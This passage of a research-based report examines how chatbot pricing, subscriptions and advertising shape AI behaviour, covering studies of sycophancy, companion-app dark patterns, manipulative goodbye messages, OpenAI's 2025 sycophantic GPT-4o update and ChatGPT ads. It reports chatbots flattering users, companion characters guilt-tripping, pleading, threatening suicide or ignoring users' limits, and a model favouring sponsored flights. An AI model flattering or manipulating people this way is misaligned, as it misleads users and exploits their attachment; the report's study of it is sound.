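Researchers could not ethically create severe dependence in a trial, so evidence about the worst cases comes from people who have already been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled each of the 391,562 messages for features such as romantic interest or claims of sentience. In a sample, its labels matched the researchers' majority judgment 78 percent of the time.

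Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages.

These findings are correlational. Romance might keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a long conversation might be more likely to turn it romantic. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also studied only people who had come to harm, so their logs can't be used to estimate how often romantic conversations end well. A company could test whether romance keeps people talking by preventing its chatbot from returning romantic interest for a random group of users, then comparing how long people stayed. Removing the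 emotional farewell messages that some companion apps use would be a different intervention.

A correlation can still influence training. A scoring model like Chai's would give romantic replies high scores because they tend to precede more messages, whether or not the romance was why people stayed.

### Whether subscriptions remove the pressure

A company without ads has less reason to prolong conversations, but it still has a reason to please its users. A subscriber who enjoys being flattered may be more likely to renew. At the invented prices used earlier, each renewal earns the company $18.50 after computing costs. If flattery raised the renewal rate from 80 to 82 percent, the company would earn an extra 37 cents per subscriber each month, even if users sent no more messages.

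Chatbots flattered people before they carried ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, but it had withdrawn an update in April 2025 for being too sycophantic. Moore and colleagues also finished collecting chat logs, most of them from ChatGPT, before the ad tests began. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages in those logs contained some form of sycophancy.

This does not prove that subscriptions caused the flattery. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Seven of the 11 were open-weight models, which people can use without a subscription. Like ChatGPT, these models were probably trained on human approval, which can produce flattery under any pricing model. Even if subscriptions did not create the flattery, they may preserve it by making it profitable.

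Other people argue that subscribers will punish flattery because they pay for useful results. A programmer can run the code and find that a chatbot has wasted their time by praising a broken program. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found some support for this in 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user who was building a start-up proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and ChatGPT endorsed them all. Others discovered flattery by asking about subjects they knew well, or by giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. Many users resented the flattery, and some wrote custom instructions to stop it.

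But Noshin and colleagues also found that some people wanted affirmation, especially those who were isolated or dealing with trauma. For them, a supportive reply may be the result they are paying for. The posts show what people complained about, but not whether they cancelled.

People may keep using a chatbot even when they recognise that it flatters them. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Several worried about becoming dependent or hearing only their own side of a story, but they rarely stopped using chatbots for that reason. Some had no affordable alternative. One could not pay $200 for therapy, ten times the monthly price of ChatGPT Plus.

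Some users may not notice the flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering model as fair or objective. Subscriptions are therefore likely to discourage flattery about a spreadsheet more than flattery about a marriage, where users are less likely to notice it.

A direct test would randomly assign subscribers to a more flattering or a less flattering version of the chatbot for several months and record who renewed. The company would need to analyse the results separately for each type of use, because the overall average could be misleading. Suppose flattery raises renewals by 2 percentage points among the three-quarters of subscribers who mostly want personal advice, and lowers them by 6 points among the quarter who mostly write code. The two effects would cancel out, so flattering everyone would leave the overall renewal rate unchanged.

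If the model flatters only the people seeking advice, however, overall renewals rise by 1.5 points, worth about 28 cents per subscriber each month. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to treat groups of users differently without being told to. If that happened here, the programmers would get honest answers and have no reason to complain, so their complaints would no longer protect the people seeking advice.

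## Audits and user studies of companion apps

Eom and colleagues distinguish apps like Replika, which sell companionship as their main product, from ChatGPT, where some users find it incidentally. The plans and add-ons of companion apps therefore show which parts of a friendship or romance a company expects people to pay for.

### What the plans sell

Replika is free to download. According to Replika, its Pro subscription lets users set their relationship status to "Romantic Partner", choose premium voices, and see messages and photos unblurred. Free users presumably receive some messages they cannot read, much as JDI Dating's free users received messages they could not answer.

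App Pricing Lab, which tracks prices in Apple's App Store, recorded Replika's US prices on March 30, 2026. Monthly plans cost $7.99 and $14.99, yearly plans cost $49.99 and $69.99, and packs of gems, the app's currency, cost from $0.99 to $19.99. Two packs, both called "Backpack of Gems", cost $5.99 and $9.99. Some of these prices may be discounts or older offers, but the reason for the difference isn't clear from the names. Replika's page in the Canadian App Store also lists an annual Ultra plan at C$114.99 and a Platinum plan at C$123.99.

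Replika users can also earn coins, gems and experience points by completing quests, such as brightening up the companion's room or exchanging photos with it. Users who reach higher levels receive daily coins and unlock features such as image generation.

Character.AI's subscription, c.ai+, cost $9.99 a month or $94.99 a year in April 2026, according to Wyse's *Character.AI pricing, features, company info, and alternatives* (2026). Replying to complaints about ads on Google Play's *Character AI* page, the company wrote that ads keep the app free, and that users can avoid them by subscribing, or for an hour by spending Charms, the app's currency. One reviewer objected that avoiding ads meant paying or collecting Charms every day. The ads therefore earn money and give free users a reason to subscribe or to return each day for Charms. Subscribers get a bonus on every pack of Charms they buy,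 according to CostBench's *Character.ai Free Plan 2026* (2026). Blockchain News reported that the company planned to add more quests and unlockable items.

The same Google Play page advertises free unlimited conversations and voice calls, but Wyse and CostBench both list unlimited calls as a paid feature.

Few users pay. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Character.AI was earning $30 million a year in July 2025, mostly from subscriptions, and puts its monthly users at 20 million. Even if all the money had come from its subscription plan, c.ai+, less than 2 percent of users would have been subscribers.

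### Five apps, from sign-up to cancellation

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) records what a new user encounters in five companion apps. The researchers started with a list of more than 130 apps, kept those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the characters, and chose the five with the most users.

A researcher used each app in three rounds, following a script. In the first round, they signed up and created a character. In the second, they tried everything available without paying. In the third, they bought some in-app currency, took out a subscription, tried the paid features and followed the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 and then 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. For the second and third rounds, two people independently annotated the recordings of each app and then compared their annotations.

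The researchers found 87 cases in which an app gave false, unclear, late or missing information, and 100 in which it steered the user's choices, for example with a large "subscribe" button and a tiny "X" to decline. They also noted 89 possible dark patterns that fitted neither group. At one point, the tester told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app.

| App | Information problems | Steered choices | Daily reward | Reply to the tester's plan to leave |
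|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | No | The character walked away, in a slightly reproachful message |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | Yes | "Why would you do that?" |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | No | "Wait, please don't go!" |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | Yes | A picture of the character looking blank |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | Yes | A question about why the user wanted to cancel their chats |

The last column shows only one reply from each app, so another test might produce different ones. Nomi has no games, levels or shop, yet its reply was the most direct plea of the five, so an app does not need to look like a game to discourage users from leaving.

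All five apps used in-app currency. Linky went furthest, with slot-machine games and random draws of cards of varying rarity, which work like loot boxes. It also put the daily reward of free currency on the subscription page, so anyone collecting it would see the paid plans. In Paradot, the tester read that the character was forming memories, clicked to see them, and got an offer to upgrade. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat.

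Replika linked purchases to the character by showing the companion behind its subscription screens and having it respond warmly when the user bought things for it. Linky, Paradot and Replika also gave the relationship a level that rose with certain actions, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy".

Rauh and colleagues also found that Linky, Nomi and Replika made misleading claims about their characters' abilities, such as "infinite" memory. Paradot advertised a "smarter, more emotionally aware" companion for paying users. Four of the five apps did not clearly explain how to unsubscribe.

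The counts are less informative than the examples. Researchers have more places to find problems in an app with more screens, which may be one reason Replika scored highest. Rauh and colleagues did not audit any other kind of app for comparison, and a small "X" on a subscription offer is not unique to companion apps. They also define a dark pattern by its effect on the user, regardless of the designer's intent, so the audit cannot show why a company chose a design. The audit covers only early use of the apps as they were in November 2025.

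### What happens when a user says goodbye

A goodbye is a good moment to test a companion app because the user has just said they want to leave. De Freitas and two colleagues held 200 conversations with each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the reply.

They looked for six tactics. A character could complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, claim to be hurt, demand an answer, ignore the goodbye, or describe physically holding the user back. The share of replies that used at least one was:

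| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4 percent, and including Flourish, a wellness-focused app, lowers the average to 31 percent. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a more recent summary of the research, gives the share as "over one-third". Chai and Flourish had the lowest rates, and they were the only two apps that the researchers tested through a developer interface. If Chai's ordinary app adds instructions that the interface leaves out, its users may get different goodbyes.

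To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange on a fictional app that included either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

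| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| The character grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| The character claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |

When the app promised one more thing, people sent about 16 times as many messages as they did after a neutral farewell. That multiple exaggerates the effect, because people hardly ever wrote again after a neutral farewell. They stayed in the chat for about 98 more seconds after the promise, compared with 16 after the neutral farewell.

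Curiosity explained much of that increase. In a third experiment, people who received the hint were more curious than those who received a neutral reply, but did not expect more enjoyment from continuing. The hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15. Anger also accounted for some of the extra messages after manipulative replies, but not for the extra time, perhaps because people sent a quick retort and left. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to go.

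According to the Harvard summary, people who thought the app was trying to manipulate them were less susceptible to the curiosity effect. A company should find the hint the most tempting tactic, because it kept people longest and those who read it were no more inclined to quit the app than those who read a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations might never notice a problem with it.

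An important weakness of these experiments is that participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had nothing else to do. Someone who needs to sleep before work might ignore the hint. A long-term user might also react more strongly to a companion that claims to be hurt than participants did after 15 minutes. People who say they would quit an app do not always cancel it.

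### Sixteen relationships

Interviews are most helpful for studying long-term use. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun their AI relationships between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, which allowed the researchers to check some memories against the companion's words.

The companions were often the ones to make a conversation more emotionally intense. One proposed to a user in an imagined playground, and another got into the user's bed in a scene where he had put them in separate rooms. Some asked for reassurance. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another companion repeatedly asked its user whether she really loved it, and would not accept her answer when she said yes.

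Several users had trouble setting limits. One told her companion that she disliked how it turned every topic towards sex, and it answered that sexuality was part of its nature. When another tried to break up with a possessive character, it threatened suicide. She said this had left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that use people's impulse to build and care for relationships to make them act in the product's interests instead of their own. Such a pattern could make a user feel cruel for cancelling, for example, whereas an ordinary dark pattern might hide the cancel button.

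The clearest link to pricing came from a user of an app called BIMOBIMO. Her AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day, and she said arguments quickly used them up, so she had to pay for more. A limit reached during an argument comes when the user badly wants to continue, as does a game's timer after a defeat. Her account does not show that anyone designed the arguments to sell messages. To test that, a researcher could count how often arguments begin just before free users reach their limit and compare this with paying users, who have no limit.

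The study's participants are not typical users. The researchers recruited them through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese app RedNote, and approached some who had already written publicly about their relationships. Participants also chose which excerpts to share. The interviews show that these things happen, but a sample of 16 people is too small to show how often.

### What users gain

Many of the same participants valued their companions. One felt lonely on a trip and sent her companion a photo of the place. It recommended a restaurant nearby and claimed to have eaten there with colleagues. She knew this was made up, but said she no longer felt lonely. A trans man with autism said his companion, which described family problems similar to his, helped his mental health enough to be worth the $40 he paid.

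Beyond these interviews, Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 paper by De Freitas and colleagues, titled *AI companions reduce loneliness*, and a randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues in which companions drew some groups' time and energy away from other people. Both results could be true of the same user, since a companion may make an evening less lonely and also make it easier to turn down an invitation. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, daily chats had no detectable effect on mental or social health, so relief after one conversation may not add up to a lasting benefit.

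Companies may also encourage users to see other people. In its 2026 App Store description, Replika advertises gentle nudges to reconnect with a friend or take a walk, though this is a marketing claim. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study said that when she told her Replika companion she wanted to go out and talk to people, it agreed that she should, then told her that until then, "you always have me."

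The benefits make heavy spending harder to interpret. Subscribers could be paying for real comfort, for relief from distress that the app helped to create, or for both. Eom and colleagues report that some users grieved when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, which suggests that they had come to rely on something they valued. The removal also shows how much power a company has when it can change an AI partner's behaviour with an update.

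### Prices, role-play and what users ask for

Subscriptions and purchases could explain all of this without advertising, because they give a company a reason to make leaving difficult. Character.AI shows ads, but its income comes mainly from subscriptions. But a chatbot's pleading with a user can also have causes unrelated to money.

The interface offers the best evidence of commercial intent. People at the companies chose to put Linky's daily reward on the subscription page and to sell Replika's gems in packs, and it is hard to think of a non-commercial purpose for either choice. The characters' words are more ambiguous evidence, because people at the companies may not have chosen them. In the audit by Rauh and colleagues, 67 of the 171 examples of humanlike design were in the interface, 84 were in model-generated text or images, and 20 could have come from either.

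A model can learn jealousy and desperate farewells from fiction. If a user asks it to play a devoted boyfriend, it may produce both without any instruction from the company. Another user created the Character.AI character that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a book who had a mental illness. General assistants behaved in similar ways. The companion that expressed worry about the student abandoning it ran on ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells mainly for other uses. This counts against the idea that such behaviour requires companion pricing, though ChatGPT's training on human approval could also have encouraged it.

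Some users also want possessive partners. Linky has a category for "yandere" characters, whose love is obsessive and sometimes violent. User demand does not explain well why a character carries on after a user tells it to stop, as happened to two of Chen and Hiniker's participants. Even then, the model may be repeating behaviour it learned that most users like.

The variation between apps is also hard to explain by price. Chai's developers had selected replies that kept users writing, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them. This may be due to the developer interface, or to the company's scoring method, which did not necessarily favour pleading at the end of a conversation.

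The hint about one more thing produced 3.4 extra messages per goodbye. At the invented prices used earlier, those messages would earn a metered service about 5 cents after computing costs and an ad-funded one about 1 cent, while a flat subscription service would lose nearly 2 cents. If a subscriber said goodbye every day, the hint would cost the company about 50 cents a month. To pay for itself on a $14.99 plan, it would have to raise the chance of renewal by almost 4 percentage points, and there is no evidence from the experiments that it would.

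A few more messages may bring a free user to another ad or to the daily limit, so companion apps have more to gain from keeping free users in a conversation than subscribers. If revenue is why the apps plead with users not to leave, free accounts should get more pleading than paid ones. An auditor could test this by opening 100 accounts on one app, saying goodbye from each, subscribing with a random half, and then saying goodbye from all of them again. Both plans would have to use the same model, because a better model might write more tactful farewells.

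If both groups got the same replies, role-play would be a more likely explanation, but the company would still share responsibility. Flourish produced no manipulative farewells in 200 attempts, so a company can offer a companion that doesn't manipulate users when they say goodbye. Pricing may have less effect on how these behaviours arise than on whether the company has a reason to remove them.

### Rules for companion apps

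Existing laws cover some of what the audits found. Linky's and Nomi's privacy policies stated that the companies could use personal data for "any purpose". Rauh and colleagues argue that this breaks the European Union's data protection law, which requires companies to limit how they use data. They compare these problems with those that led Italy's data protection authority to fine Replika €5 million.

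The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. This may do little for users of companion apps, since Chen and Hiniker's participants already knew. One was moved when his companion said she wished she could cook for him, even though, as he put it, both of them knew she was virtual. The Act also prohibits purposefully manipulative techniques in some circumstances, but it is unclear whether this covers a pleading farewell. Rauh and colleagues want the EU to classify services that encourage relationships as high-risk, and to require safety assessments before release and incident reports afterwards. California's SB 243 already requires incident reports.

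Companion apps can be hard to classify. Eom and colleagues note that regulators often treat them as general wellness apps, which receive little oversight, and Apple lists Replika under "Health & Fitness". Eom and colleagues doubt that warnings about time spent will help much, because they depend on informed users choosing to stop. Their interviewees knew about the risks and kept using their companions. Most of what they wanted from governments was regulation short of a ban.

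Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, reports that Character.AI was working to bar under-18s from open-ended chats while still letting them use its "Stories" feature. Age limits like this are hard to enforce because users enter their own date of birth, so a 15-year-old can claim to be 20. In May 2026, Google Play still rated the app as suitable for teenagers.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act could address the sales methods more directly. Rauh and colleagues want it to name generative AI services, including companions, in the EU's list of unfair practices. If its requirement to show real-money prices for virtual currency covered companion apps as well as games, users could see what a character's new outfit cost before buying it. A requirement to let users leave would be fairly easy to check, because an inspector could repeat the goodbye test on any app.

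Protecting people from changes to a relationship they pay for would be harder. Nomi, HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky all reserve the right to change their terms immediately and without notice. A month's notice would give someone who has spent two years with one companion time to decide whether to keep paying, save old conversations, or say goodbye before the character changes. The same notice would matter little to most subscribers of a music service, who could find the same songs elsewhere.

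## What AI companies have promised and done

Users of general assistants have also seen a chatbot's personality change suddenly. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

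OpenAI trains its models by scoring their replies on several things, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

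An invented example shows how a change in weighting can do this. Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job to sell ice sculptures. A frank reply gets 8 on the main score and 4 for approval, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If approval counts a fifth as much as the main score, the frank reply scores higher, 8.8 to 7.8. If approval counts half as much, the flattering reply scores higher, 10.5 to 10, and training makes flattery more likely.

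OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and released the update. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

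This episode is the closest real-world parallel to the experiments where training on approval produced flattery. ChatGPT's consumer revenue came mainly from subscriptions at the time, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone added the thumbs-up score to increase renewals. A developer might use the score because a thumbs-down usually means a bad answer. OpenAI also had an interest in presenting the episode as a technical mistake, and it published neither the weights nor a measurement of how much more sycophantic the model had become.

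According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The effect of this change depends largely on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If it asks users a month later whether the advice helped, they can report that it didn't. If it counts who is still subscribed, it will count users who have become dependent as satisfied.

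OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over bad behaviour even when users liked the new version. The second promise matters more, because keeping it could mean giving up a more commercially successful product.

### Targets for growth

OpenAI aimed for one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and missed, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, and too many subscribers were leaving. The Decoder attributes the shortfall mainly to competition from Google's Gemini and from Anthropic. In November 2025, the New York Times had reported that ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, wanted to raise daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

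None of these targets measures how long people spend with the chatbot. Someone who asks one question a week adds as much to the weekly total as someone who chats for three hours every night. A daily target gives more weight to habitual use, since someone who returns every day is counted seven times a week. OpenAI could therefore pursue either target without optimising for time spent. A chatbot that ended conversations early but gave users a reason to return the next day would do well on both.

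According to PPC Land, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" on December 2, 2025, and postponed advertising and other projects so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The delay fits the prediction by Zhang and colleagues that strong rivals make ad-free replies more valuable to a provider. But only about six weeks later, OpenAI announced that ads were coming. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, the company took in $20 billion in 2025 but projected $115 billion of capital spending by 2029.

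### The promises about ads

On January 16, 2026, OpenAI published its principles for advertising. It said ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would always be separate and clearly labelled. Advertisers would not see conversations, and OpenAI would never sell them users' data. Users would always have a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan. The company also promised to put trust and user experience ahead of revenue, and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. During its test of ads, it would show none to users who said they were under 18 or who it predicted were under 18, and none near topics such as health, mental health or politics.

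OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of ads in the United States, which began on February 9 for adults on the Free and Go plans. Only Free users could turn the ads off, in exchange for fewer messages. Many of the heaviest free users probably keep the ads because they need the messages most. A Go subscriber who wanted no ads would have to pay another $12 a month for Plus or return to Free.

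The launch announcement also listed what would "always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. The list did not include the pledge about time spent, but OpenAI referred readers back to the January principles, so it had not withdrawn that pledge.

In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, journalist John Battelle (2026) noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new ad formats, objectives and ways for businesses to interact with users. He thought the first ads looked harmless but compared them to the early ads on Google and Facebook, which became far more sophisticated.

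Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the week the test began and explained her decision in the New York Times. She expected the first ads to follow the company's principles, but worried that a growing ad business would give OpenAI strong reasons to override them later. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on this information could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood.

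ChatGPT Ads Info's *How do ChatGPT ads work?* also describes a December 2025 report in The Information about internal mock-ups in which sponsored content might receive priority in replies. OpenAI denied that the mock-ups reflected its plans. Companies design many things they never release, so mock-ups are weak evidence about a product, but these would suggest that someone had considered the option.

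### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

In October 2026, OpenAI explained how it selects ads for ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes two ways of finding candidate ads. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations of its meaning, then looks for ads with similar representations. A separately trained language model also reads the conversation and suggests ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that this model can interpret what a user wants over several messages.

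The candidates then compete in OpenAI's relevance-weighted auction. Suppose a hotel chain bids $5 a click and has a relevance score of 0.4, while a small guesthouse bids $3 and scores 0.8. Multiplying each bid by its relevance score gives the hotel 2.0 and the guesthouse 2.4, so the guesthouse wins. In the standard version of this auction, it pays $2.50 a click, just enough to beat the hotel. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click.

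OpenAI says that the system that writes ChatGPT's replies works separately from the ad system, and that the reply still arrives if the ad system is slow or fails. AI Beat (2026) summarises an analysis of ChatGPT's web traffic, which found that ads reach the browser in the same data stream as the answer's text. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, because one stream can carry the output of two systems. But the analysis can't confirm that the systems are independent, since the browser receives only their output.

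Even completely separating ads from the model would protect only the reply being written. If OpenAI used ad revenue to decide which version of ChatGPT to release, ads could influence the answers even if no ad were ever shown to the model. Taken literally, OpenAI's promise rules this out too, but its description of the ad system does not show that the company avoids it.

The separation will also become harder to define as the ads change. According to Stellar Moments, users can already press a button to ask ChatGPT about an ad, which adds the ad to the conversation as if they had pasted a link. The model is then discussing a sponsor's product. The Next Web's *OpenAI is hiring ad-tech firms to make ChatGPT ads talk back* (2026) reported plans for ads that converse with the user. Asad Awan, who works on OpenAI's ads, told AI Ad Economy (*OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*) that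 he expected formats to become "more native" (closer to the surrounding product). A sponsored chatbot inside ChatGPT could be clearly labelled and still use the persuasive tactics that worked so well in the book experiment.

Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reported a test of another format, ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows them during image generation. These ads give OpenAI some revenue from a delay that would otherwise only annoy people. Deliberately slowing image generation would still hurt OpenAI if users moved to a faster rival.

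### From $100 million to $3 billion

OpenAI reports ad revenue as an annualised rate, which takes recent revenue and converts it to a full year at the same pace.

| Time in 2026 | Annualised ad revenue |
|---|---|
| Late March | Over $100 million |
| August 31 | $1 billion |
| Before the holiday shopping season | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, November 30 | $3 billion |

In March, about 85 percent of users were eligible for ads but fewer than 20 percent saw one on a given day, according to The Star's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). OpenAI could therefore have shown many more ads without making conversations longer. By September 24, businesses could advertise in 63 countries, up from one in April, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026). MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in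 ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has also tested showing several advertisers in one box, and The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that it has made deals with two ad-technology companies to fill unsold space.

The latest figure probably overstates advertising revenue in a normal year. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar gave it just after one of the busiest shopping days, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the pace may not last. OpenAI expected about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, so advertising remained a small part of its business.

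Ad revenue of $3 billion a year works out to $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, less than the price of one click at the suggested bids. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year. If ads made a free user just over one percentage point less likely to subscribe for a year, they would cost OpenAI more than they earned from the average user. The company therefore still has a strong financial reason not to drive away people who might pay, but a much weaker reason not to drive away the many users who never will.

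How advertisers pay also affects the incentive. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisers in most campaigns now pay by the click or aim for an outcome such as a sale. A short conversation about mattresses may therefore produce more clicks than a long one about loneliness. This weakens the argument that ads reward OpenAI for endless conversation, but strengthens the concern that they reward bringing up purchases. Advertisers can also install software that reports sales to OpenAI, so the company can learn which conversations end in a purchase. It would need that information if it ever decided to train a model to sell.

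### Which promises outsiders can check

Some of OpenAI's promises concern things that anyone can see on the screen, while others concern decisions inside the company.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What requires internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled, separate ads | How the ads look | Very little |
| A way to avoid ads | The plans and settings | Very little |
| No ads for minors or near sensitive topics | What test accounts receive | How often the age and topic filters fail |
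| Private conversations | What advertisers' reports contain | Where the data goes inside OpenAI |
| Answers independent of ads | Differences between accounts with and without ads | Whether revenue affects training or releases |
| No optimising for time spent | Whether replies try to prolong a chat | Which metrics decide product changes |

The last two matter most for honesty and dependence and are the hardest to verify. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product. That is true of one user reading one reply, but researchers comparing thousands of replies could detect some kinds of favouritism.

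OpenAI's own evidence is inconclusive. In March, it reported that ads had no effect on "consumer trust metrics" and that few users dismissed them. In August, it described its measures of trust and relevance as strong. It gave no figures, and neither statement addressed whether ads changed the answers. People can also trust a chatbot when they shouldn't. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, people rated a chatbot with hidden ads as more credible than one without ads. An average over all users can also hide a loss of trust among those who saw ads. If a fifth of users saw ads and their trust fell by 5 points, the average would fall by only 1.

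A more direct test would compare how often replies mention advertisers' products before and after ads began. Britain got ads in August, six months after the United States, and during those months the free product was the same in both countries except for the ads. If replies about travel normally mention an advertiser 10 percent of the time, a researcher would need about 3,800 replies from each country to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 12 percent. Both sets would have to come from the same model. A company could obtain them easily, but an outsider would need to have saved them at the time, because OpenAI keeps replacing its models.

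This comparison would still miss any change that affected both countries. Regulators are better placed to investigate such changes. The FTC can sue a company for deceiving consumers about its practices and can demand internal documents, including records of which metrics the company used to decide on a release.

### Companies that chose differently

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, sponsored links and paid product placement. It argued that people often discuss private matters with Claude, and that ad revenue would give the company a reason to increase engagement even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It gave the example of a user who has trouble sleeping, where an assistant with advertisers might look for something to sell as well as for the cause.

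This reasoning fits the economic models reasonably well, but Anthropic had less to lose than OpenAI because it earned most of its money from businesses and developers and had far fewer free users to support. It also used the pledge in its marketing, running Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots for interrupting personal advice with ads. Altman called the commercials dishonest and defended OpenAI's own model, arguing that advertising lets the company serve people who can't afford a subscription.

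Visible ads make a breach of the pledge easy to spot, and Anthropic promised to explain its reasons if it changed the policy. The pledge does not remove the incentives that come with subscriptions. Anthropic still profits if a flattering reply makes someone more likely to renew, or if a user who reaches a limit buys credits.

Meta uses chats with its AI assistant to sell ads that appear elsewhere, such as on Facebook and Instagram. In October 2025, it announced that it would use these chats to personalise people's feeds and ads from December 16. Someone who chats about hiking might later see an ad for boots on Instagram. Meta promised not to use conversations about religion, health, politics and several other sensitive subjects this way. Users could opt out only by avoiding the assistant, and the change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

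Under this arrangement, a chatbot can make money without showing ads. Once Meta knows that a user hikes, a tenth message about hiking adds little, but asking what else the user enjoys could reveal a new interest. Meta therefore has a reason to favour a chatbot that gets people to talk about themselves, even in short conversations. This incentive doesn't show whether Meta has trained its assistant to do so. OpenAI's practice is closer to Meta's than its separate ad boxes suggest, because it may also use a person's wider ChatGPT activity to choose ads, depending on the country and the user's settings.

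Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google had no plans to put ads in the Gemini app, though it already showed them in its search engine's AI features. A statement about current plans is weaker than a pledge, and Google's search advertising made it easier to hold off on ads in Gemini. Microsoft has shown ads in its chatbot, originally called Bing Chat, since 2023.

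Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from its chatbot, Grok. This plan went further than the others because it would have put sponsors in the chatbot's advice. It also most closely resembles the sponsored-flight tests, in which Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive flight more often than the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did.

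### When a flat fee rewards serving less

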